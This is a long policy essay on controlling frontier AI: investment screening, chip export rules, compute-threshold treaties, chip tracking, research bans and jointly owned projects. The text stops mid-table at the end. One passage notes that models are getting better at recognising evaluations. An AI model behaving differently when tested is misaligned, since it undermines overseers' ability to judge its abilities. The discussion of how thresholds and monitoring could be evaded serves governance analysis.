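Competition authorities review deals in which one company gains control of another. The European Commission normally takes the case if the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million in the EU. It can demand changes to the deal or prohibit it. In 2001 it stopped General Electric from buying Honeywell for about $42 billion, although both companies were American and the US authorities had approved the purchase with conditions.

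That makes merger control the closest existing example of a supranational body with a veto over a large American investment. The Commission could enforce its decision because both companies wanted to keep selling in Europe. US competition agencies, by contrast, usually have to persuade a court to block a merger. China's market regulator can prohibit a deal or set conditions itself. In 2020 it attached conditions to Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli-American maker of networking equipment.

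Merger review has two serious weaknesses as a way to control AI. First, officials assess whether a deal harms competition, so a merger of two rival AI developers could fail the test even if it slowed a dangerous race. Second, officials can act only when control of a company changes. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, but in March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided that their partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. A company that grows by building its own data centres does not need merger approval.

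### Chip sales and building permits

AI data centres need chips, so whoever approves chip sales can block an investment without controlling its funding. For the most advanced chips, that is usually the US Commerce Department. In November 2026 it issued an interim rule aimed at data centres abroad that rent out their computing power. Without such a rule, a developer that could not buy chips could rent them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to these data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

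The US government can also attach financial conditions to chip exports. In 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI processors to China if they paid it part of the revenue, one of several deals described in TLT's *AI sovereignty and the Intel precedent*. The payments did not make the buyers' AI safer. Chip controls also fail when smugglers evade them or buyers find another supplier, and they give the government little control over chips already delivered.

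Local officials usually decide whether a data centre can be built, and they consider land, water, noise and electricity. They can refuse a permit or limit the site's size. *算力即控制权* (高雅, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says the Netherlands has halted new data centres above 70 megawatts since 2022. *أمريكا تنقلب على مراكز البيانات* (Al Bayan, 2026) reports that American voters voted against data-centre expansion in November. A local refusal normally moves a project to another town or country, and the officials have no duty to consider what the computers will do.

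Some governments now treat data centres as security assets. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns developers that foreign adversaries may target American sites for their sensitive data, advanced chips and vulnerable control systems. PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026) observes that US federal regulators already influence the form and scale of AI infrastructure without a general AI law. In the Netherlands, investors must report a deal that gives them 30% or more of the votes if the data centre has at least 50 megawatts of capacity. German officials may review sites as small as 3.5 megawatts. Britain reviews only data centres that serve certain public bodies but plans to add all those that third parties operate.

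### Government shareholdings

A government can also become a part-owner of a company, usually after negotiating over something the company needs, such as a grant or permission for a deal. Its power over the company then depends on the terms of its shares. In 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It has much more power over US Steel, where it holds a single "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters or transferring production abroad. The White House demanded this share before letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company.

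China has used small stakes in a similar way. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down several golden shares because they restricted the free movement of capital.

Unlike most of the other powers, a golden share works even when a company pays for a project with its own money. But a government that profits from a company's growth may hesitate to slow it down, and a company that needs nothing from the government has little reason to issue the share.

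### A 50-billion-dollar project

Suppose three investors plan a $50 billion data centre in Germany. An American AI developer would pay $20 billion, a German pension fund $20 billion and a Chinese investment fund $10 billion.

| Stage | Who could stop it | How the project might continue |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese fund commits its money | China's NDRC and Ministry of Commerce | Another investor supplies the $10 billion |
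| The American developer commits its money | The US Treasury, if the venture with the Chinese fund will work on AI or chips that the rules cover | The venture only owns and rents out the building |
| The German fund commits its money | No investment-screening authority, as the money is domestic | No change needed |
| The partners form a joint company | The European Commission, on competition grounds, if the deal meets its size and control tests | One partner takes control and the others lend |
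| The company buys an existing German data-centre operator | The German government | The partners build a new site, if German law leaves it unscreened |
| Construction begins | Local planning authorities; the grid operator could withhold a connection | The partners choose another site |
| The company orders American chips | The US Commerce Department, if it requires a licence for the buyer or destination | The company uses other chips |

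China could remove a fifth of the money but could not stop the project if another investor replaced that share. The United States could do more, because it could refuse to supply chips unless the Chinese fund left. No authority in the table would ask whether a model the developer might train there could endanger people in a fourth country.

If a transnational body had to approve every AI project costing more than $10 billion, the partners could stay below the threshold by dividing the site among six companies that spent about $8.3 billion each. If the threshold applied to annual spending, one company could avoid it by spreading the $50 billion over six years. The body would therefore have to add up spending over the whole life of the project by companies with common owners, a shared site or linked computers.

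If the American developer paid the full $50 billion out of retained earnings, most of the reviews in the table would not apply, because no foreign fund would invest and no company would change hands. Only the checks on local permits and chip sales would remain. A threshold based on money raised from outsiders would also miss the project, whereas one based on spending would cover it if the body could find the project in the developer's accounts. For Amazon, $50 billion would be less than a quarter of this year's capital budget.

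Physical thresholds are harder to avoid. A $50 billion site might draw about one gigawatt at recent prices. Its owners would have to split it into 21 pieces to stay below the Dutch threshold of 50 megawatts, or 286 to stay below Germany's threshold of 3.5 megawatts. But with a very low threshold, the body would have to examine many ordinary data centres that will never train a frontier model.

### From national advantage to a common rule

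Governments use these powers mainly for their own benefit. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) calls the United States an extreme example because it has limited China's access to chips, personal data and capital. The economist Joan Robinson defined beggar-thy-neighbour policies as those that benefit one nation at the expense of the rest. Aaronson finds that such measures tend to help countries that already have the largest technology firms, and that they could reduce trust between states.

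Recent plans fit her account. In November 2026 Trump proposed a tax on American companies that build data centres abroad (Deutscher (2026), *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*), though Hale (2026), in *We're going to keep it all in this country*, described the plan as a ban. The European Commission told the European Parliament that it intends to set conditions on foreign investment in strategic sectors, partly to make European industry more competitive. Policies adopted for selfish reasons can still reduce danger. In the model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a longer lead allows the front-runner to take more precautions. Export controls could therefore make the race safer if the leader used its lead that way, but they could equally prompt a rival to hurry.

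A transnational body could not use these powers unchanged. National officials ask whether a foreign investor threatens their country, but no investor is foreign to a world body. It would need a different test, such as whether a project could cause serious harm in any country, and would have to apply it to domestic investors too. New construction and investment from retained profits would also have to trigger a review.

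States would have to write the transnational body's decisions into their own laws, so that banks could not lend to prohibited projects and planning offices could not approve them. They would also have to give its staff access to company accounts and chip orders. The six members of the European Coal and Steel Community gave a common authority some influence over investment in the 1950s, but only in those two industries. For AI, the United States would have to make the hardest concession, which is to let the body decide on chip export licences. Otherwise, the Commerce Department could stop a project the body had approved, or allow chips to reach one it had refused.

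### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes opening AI companies to more investors instead of restricting capital. One or more corporations would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security, and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. The host country, probably the United States, would still set safety rules and could halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" in a more complete form, and says he offers it for comparison, without a very high level of conviction.

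He gives three reasons for the plan. Property law is older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AI. Foreign governments and wealthy individuals would have less reason to sabotage or race against a company they partly owned. And current owners might accept the plan, whereas a project run by the United Nations would take power away from them.

Bostrom also argues that the result would be fairer than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared a project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90–0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the comparison is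 more informative about profits than about power.

Bostrom's example has three classes of shares. Anyone could buy class A shares, with one vote each. Class B shares would carry 10 votes and class C shares 1,000, and the company could restrict both to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 989 out of every 1,000 shares were class A, 10 were class B and one was class C, there would be 2,089 votes. The owner of the class C share would have 48% of the votes but receive 0.1% of the profits. A foreign state that bought 200 class A shares, the 20% limit Bostrom suggests for any one country, would have under 10% of the votes. His numbers are only illustrations, but a company with this structure could spread its profits around the world and leave control with a few founders.

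Existing law is another obstacle. A Chinese state fund that tried to buy 20% of a leading American AI company would face review by CFIUS, which Bostrom acknowledges can block foreign stakes or limit their voting rights. China's treatment of Manus suggests that Beijing would be just as unwilling to let Americans buy its best companies. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* records the related objection that even the United States might not be able to credibly promise to leave the company alone. Bostrom replies that this affects whether governments will adopt the model, not whether it is desirable, and that foreigners' demand for American bonds shows they still trust US financial commitments. But a government could be much more tempted to seize a company with vast profits and military importance than to default on its bonds.

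This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain can fail because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it has grown stronger. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving foreign countries digital keys to those in the United States. If nine countries held keys and the computers needed messages from at least four to keep running, any six could shut them down by withholding their messages. This would give the countries a shared veto over the project, which the United States would have to accept on its own soil.

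Other critics say the model would do too little about rogue AI or misuse and would not help bring about a pause. Bostrom answers that governments could add measures against most of these dangers, but concedes that a pause would need a different plan. He also accepts that the host might refuse to sell its best AI abroad, which would leave foreign shareholders with dividends but not the technology. He accepts too that rivals would not abandon their own projects for the influence shareholders have today.

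The computer engineer Wei Dai objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors who had increased the risk of human extinction. Bostrom thinks it might be wrong to punish people financially for following the incentives of the present system, and prefers moral praise and blame. He would allow higher taxes, though not rates near 100%. Wider ownership might make shareholders somewhat more careful, since they would include more of the people a disaster would harm. But shareholders' votes would depend on their wealth, and the poorest countries would have almost no votes.

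## Controlling research and training: licences, thresholds and inspection

Officials who review an investment usually cannot tell which models a data centre will later train. Rules on training and research apply when a company starts to build a particular model or test a particular idea, so they can target dangerous work more precisely. Such rules also require outsiders to examine companies' and scientists' work much more closely.

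*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out such controls in a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. The team, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that ran the system from day to day. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

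### Limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the total compute they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so training it would have been illegal. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Companies could keep running those models, so OpenAI could keep selling access to ChatGPT, but it could not train a successor on the same scale.

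Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do rather than how much compute is used to train it. They chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ban at a level they expected to be safe with 2025 methods, with some margin for better methods.

Under the draft, a French company that wanted to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would have to give the technical body its training code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to its training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. The draft gives France no matching right over American or Chinese runs.

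The technical body could also make exceptions, including for runs above 10^24 FLOP, if it considered the purpose safe. The draft mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

### Finding and monitoring the chips

A limit on training compute works only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft requires owners to keep any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Running efficiently, these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. People with small clusters could therefore do some training unsupervised, but would take impractically long to reach the prohibited level.

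Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they were, under monitoring. Small clusters would move into larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

To find existing chips, governments would require owners to report them and compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. They would also use satellite images, electricity data, interviews with people who build data centres, and tips from whistleblowers. They would start with the largest sites, aiming to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Relatively few sites hold most of the chips, so these stages would cover most of the world's AI compute. The draft's appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, although the treaty text gives governments only 120 days to register all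 of them.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within one country, and treat broken chips as working until the technical body certified their destruction. The Executive Council could cap annual production so that no state could stockpile chips for a breakout.

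Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering customers' questions does, so slower cables could let a data centre serve customers but not train large models. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Secure monitoring built into the chips could replace some visits, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop.

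### How a fixed threshold loses its effect

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. The method, which Epoch AI also describes, places models on a common capability scale, then uses their training compute to separate gains due to more compute from those due to better software.

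If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP must fall to 10^24 / g^t after t years to keep out models of the same capability. With sixfold growth, it must fall to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP after two years and below 10^22 after about 2.6 years (log 100 / log 6). From then on, a training run that the draft leaves completely unregulated could produce a model as capable as those the ban was meant to prevent.

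Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold growth, which would give 4.2 years. The next table applies the sixfold estimate to their figures for the speed of different clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach the same capability after two years of sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 47 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 8 hours |
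| 100 | 117 days | 3 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 days |

The largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored would need 20 days instead of two years. To restore the original margin, the technical body would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to less than half an H100.

The real decline could be slower for small clusters, because some of the most important improvements help large training runs more than small ones. It could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

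Evidence from inside a leading company supports the general concern. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated such figures.

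Proposals differ greatly on where to set a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that specify a level. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, 10^24 FLOP, another plan proposes 10^25, and two propose 10^27. A ban at 10^27 would not have stopped any of the Claude models that Kaplan describes as below 10^26, although both plans also require licences from 10^25 upwards. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, it will cover the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest proposals in less than four years. How quickly a body can lower its threshold may therefore matter more than where it starts. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Executive Council's approval.

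A limit could instead use a measure that reflects improvements in algorithms. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that loss does not reflect what models learn from rewards in post-training, such as how to write code.

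A regulator that keeps lowering its compute threshold has to supervise more people every year. Scher and colleagues expect it would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The alternative is to slow the research that makes lower thresholds necessary. Controlling chips also helps slow research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But chip controls would not stop people from finding better methods with the chips they had, so the draft restricts the research itself.

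### Restricting research

The draft covers research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. States would have to punish prohibited research and prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

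That line would be hard to draw. A hospital researcher's method for training a diagnostic model with half the data might work for any model. The technical body would often have to classify a project before anybody knew its results.

US law offers a partial precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Both restrictions cover narrow subjects, whereas better training methods are useful in almost every industry that uses AI.

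The draft depends heavily on this part working. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) gives an informal estimate, which he calls speculative, that a ban would cut total frontier research effort to 1–10% of its former level. If efficiency then grew by 20% a year instead of sixfold, the hundredfold gap between the draft's two main thresholds would last about 25 years instead of 2.6. The 20% figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured how progress responds to a ban.

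### Checking what researchers do

Few people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for everyone relevant. Inspectors could interview many of these people and keep track of where they worked.

Their experiments are much harder to monitor. Scher cites a study that found that around half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the draft would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers who want to improve the best models therefore need bigger tests, which inspectors are more likely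 to notice.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or discourage violations. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. One model for rewarding informants is the US securities regulator, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

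Scher prefers automated checks for known companies. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations to inspectors, although they would have to be sure that the system was reliable and that nobody could deceive it. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, so a team that had secretly found a better algorithm would risk detection if it used the algorithm in a monitored data centre. Interviews and whistleblower schemes could start quickly, but reliable checks on chip use still need a lot of development.

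AI systems that do research weaken several of these methods. The draft lets companies keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is now out of date. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI is increasingly helping to build the next version of itself. Inspectors would therefore have to check what people ask existing models to do, as well as what companies train. With AI doing some of the work, a secret project could also need fewer employees, so fewer people could report it. Inspectors would face fewer objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring scientists, but software is easier to copy and harder to find.

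### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a measure stops working. They divide enforcement into stopping violations at known sites, keeping new chips out of unknown sites, and finding chips already hidden.

They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable as thresholds fall. Inspectors could shut down a known site, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. The third task becomes much harder, because a small data centre looks like an ordinary commercial building and uses about as much electricity.

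Facilities that nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, below which detection becomes much less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government deliberately concealed it. They note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Other records could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, but around a million chips might still be unaccounted for. That does not mean anyone has gathered them in a secret facility.

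A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours. The threshold for the draft's ban is therefore already too low for satellites alone to enforce, and inspectors would depend on sales records and people willing to give them information. The draft's penalties, which range from sanctions to military force, could deter only those who expected to be caught.

The estimate of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which could cause problems sooner than the technical limits do. Their findings favour an early agreement over a late one, because better algorithms make each hidden chip more useful. The findings also cast doubt on whether chip controls could support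 a halt lasting decades, unless the research ban worked unusually well.

### Costs to science, privacy and trade secrets

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. People who think that risk is much smaller, or that a halt would fail, have good reason to reject the agreement, because the losses to science would begin at once.

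Researchers unsure about the rules might avoid even legal projects, particularly if a mistake could lead to prison. Governments already try to influence sensitive research without a treaty. In December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography.

Inspection also exposes information about people who have nothing to do with AI research, because training data can contain medical or banking records. The draft would require logs of inspectors' access to data and forbid inspectors to take storage devices away. Checks on how people use existing models would be more intrusive, because software would have to read users' questions and the models' answers. Scher's list also includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices. He warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression.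 That risk is greatest where courts cannot restrain the security services.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is the greater threat to freedom, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only if someone is likely to build a superintelligence soon and keep control of it. Automated checks would reduce the number of people who saw private data, but whoever chose what the software looked for would still have considerable power.

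Companies worry most about disclosing their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this concern limits even voluntary inspection. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could publish its main conclusions and say that it had left material out, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. The public therefore learned much less than the inspectors and had to rely on METR's judgement.

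Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so Chinese officials could see the code of an American company's permitted training runs. Limiting those runs to approved methods would protect some secrets, but the data and engineering behind the runs could still be valuable to a rival.

Anthropic proposes a less intrusive arrangement. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would report incidents and check figures such as how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. Foreign governments would not need access to the company's code, but Anthropic would have designed its own inspection.

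### Certifying national regulators

An international body could certify countries rather than inspect companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose such a body, an International AI Organization, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted them in law and could enforce them. National regulators would license companies and inspect their work.

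Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them. If Brazil lost its certificate, for example, European countries could block a Brazilian company's AI products, and chip suppliers abroad could refuse its orders. Countries might also have to apply these trade rules to keep their own certificates. A government that ignored a friendly state's violation would then risk its own access to foreign markets.

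International aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency sets standards and audits national authorities, and the United States can bar airlines from countries that fail to meet them. This system leaves enforcement to governments that already have inspectors and courts.

Certification would protect trade secrets better than the draft treaty, because a company would show its code only to its own country's regulator. Trager and colleagues chose this structure partly because they feared that states would use international inspections to acquire technology, as some are believed to have done in the nuclear field. Small countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

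The threat of exclusion would work best against countries that depend on others for AI. To punish the United States, the other members would have to give up American AI services and might lose access to American chips. The plan also exempts military and intelligence projects, so a government could hold a certificate for its civilian industry while running a dangerous programme of its own.

### Licences based on capability

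Any of these bodies could base licences on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes tests in which novices work through a simulation of steps towards a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. Evaluators measure how much the model improves the novices' success. Some developers already specify in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. A regulator could turn these voluntary limits into licence conditions.

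A licence that tests for dangerous abilities would still work as training became more efficient, because even a small model would fail if it could help someone make a weapon. Large models without dangerous abilities could still pass. The licensing body would also have less need to restrict research in general, because it could focus on the resulting models.

It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A failed test may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right way to use the model, and Scher notes that models are becoming better at recognising tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that low scores once gave a rough ceiling on what a model could do. By early 2026, however, the best models were approaching the top of even METR's tests of long tasks. A near-perfect score shows that a model can do at least that much, but not how much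 more it can do.

A body could combine the two approaches by using compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which of those a company could release. It would still make the release decision after training, when the company already had the model and could be using it internally.

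## A single jointly owned AI project

States that jointly owned an AI project could decide what to train, whereas a regulator that tests finished models can act only after a company has built them. The United States proposed international ownership for nuclear energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. States have not yet built a frontier AI model together, but researchers have designed several ways to do it.

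In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Other designs copy CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. The Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues would bring together countries other than the United States and China. A rival design would share costs among American allies but leave the decisions to the US government.

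| Design | Members | Funding | Owner of the models | Private firms | Claimed effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Member states, with no set formula | The consortium, which shares the benefits | Banned from large training runs | Ends it |
| Shared laboratory (CERN) | Mostly European states | Contributions based on national income | The laboratory, which publishes its results | Supply equipment and use the results | No limit on outside projects |
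| Shareholder consortium (Intelsat) | Nine founders, then anyone who buys in | Sale of shares | The consortium | Build the models under contract | Creates a long lead, so the project can slow down |
| Blueprint | Mid-sized economies | Money, chips, data and staff | Members decide, probably with licences | Get cheap access and build products | Encourages others to compete on safety |
| US-led alliance | The United States and allied democracies | Governments and companies | Left open, with first access for the United States | Partners that share costs and profits | Creates a clear lead over China |

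The CERN entries apply that laboratory's own rules to AI.

### A worldwide monopoly

Under MAGIC, member states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP everywhere except in the consortium's own facility. Cloud companies would refuse larger jobs. Members would also track advanced chips and stop selling chips and chipmaking machines to states that stayed outside the consortium or broke the rules.

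Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to rebuild them in a form they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded. All members would receive the first products, which would be narrow scientific tools, for example for medicine.

*Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a global cap on compute and argues that the cap would let the consortium study dangerous systems without being drawn into a race. That holds if every capable state obeys the cap. If China stayed out, MAGIC would merge the Western projects and make them wait for safety proofs while a Chinese project continued. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, but they imagine the United States and a few other countries first imposing bans at home and later turning them into a treaty.

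They also expect enforcement within each country to be easy, because cloud companies already measure their customers' training runs. But Google and Meta train mostly on chips that they or their parent companies own, so enforcement would rely on them to measure their own runs.

Secrecy is a harder problem for MAGIC. A method that gets the same ability from a smaller model could make the consortium's work safer, but anyone who applied it to a large model would get a much more powerful one. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the consortium to vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. Most members would have to trust a laboratory whose most important work they could not see, and might wait years for the benefits.

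### CERN and Intelsat as models

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and small countries. Its convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, agrees that a joint AI project would resemble CERN in cost but argues that it would differ in security. Rival states can share an accelerator because its results give neither a weapon. But AI training methods have military uses, and a spy who copied a model's weights would have the model. Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

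The argument from cost has also weakened. In 2024 Belfield thought that a computing cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be one of the largest corporate investments ever, and that a firm building one would be betting its existence on it. Two years later, Amazon's capital budget for a single year is that large. American companies can evidently raise the money without governments. Pooling money still makes sense for countries such as Canada or the Netherlands, which have no company of that size.

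Intelsat began in 1964 as a commercial venture owned by states. The United States held about 61% at first, and votes were based on investment. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, prefers this model because it expects people to use AGI mainly for commerce. Forethought says it does not currently plan to take the research further.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Taiwan matters even more to that supply, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

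The United States would hold 52% of the shares in the project, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that stop training frontier models of their own and do not attack members. Countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. It would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders to deploy a model or release its weights.

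The consortium would own its models but pay a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build them. In Bostrom's plan for open global investment, the companies would keep ownership. Half the consortium's data centres would be in the United States, and every founder could switch them off. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, so that no government could take the model and leave.

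Members would need permission for any training run outside the project above 10^27 FLOP, and would have to show that the resulting model could not do much AI research by itself. That limit is high enough for companies to keep building models like today's, but Forethought would let the consortium lower it. The project would also fund training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI at first, which Forethought accepts in return for a lead long enough to slow down later.

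The United States had a commercial reason to want partners in Intelsat, because an international call needed a ground station at each end, but an American AI model works without foreign partners. Forethought responds that allies could offer money, researchers and secure chip supplies, or threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that chip factories depend on. It concedes that such threats become plausible mainly if governments expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, and it thinks governments are less likely to expect this than something milder.

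American control of Intelsat did not last, because the permanent agreement, in force from 1973, limited any member to 40% of the votes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* likewise recommends that the first AGI project have temporary rules and a deadline for replacing them. By the deadline, however, the United States might have the most powerful technology in the world on its own soil, and much less reason to give up votes than it had with Intelsat.

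### Could the Blueprint reach the frontier?

Abecassis and colleagues call their intended members "bridge powers", meaning countries with good researchers, data and computers but not enough of each to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that without the partnership, such countries have to choose between falling behind and depending on American or Chinese models, which a foreign government could cut off. The partnership would have a few central laboratories, with other data centres spread among the members. Each country could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and its rights to use the models could depend on how much it gave.

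The Blueprint puts the American share of AI compute at 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. It counts 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. These totals come from a list of known clusters and are far too low, since OpenAI alone was using more than the American total by the end of 2025. The proportions are more useful, and by the Blueprint's count the rest of the G7 has less than a tenth of the American capacity.

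Its cost estimates assume that past trends continue, with the price of a leading training run growing 2.4-fold a year and the price of a leading cluster growing 1.9-fold.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
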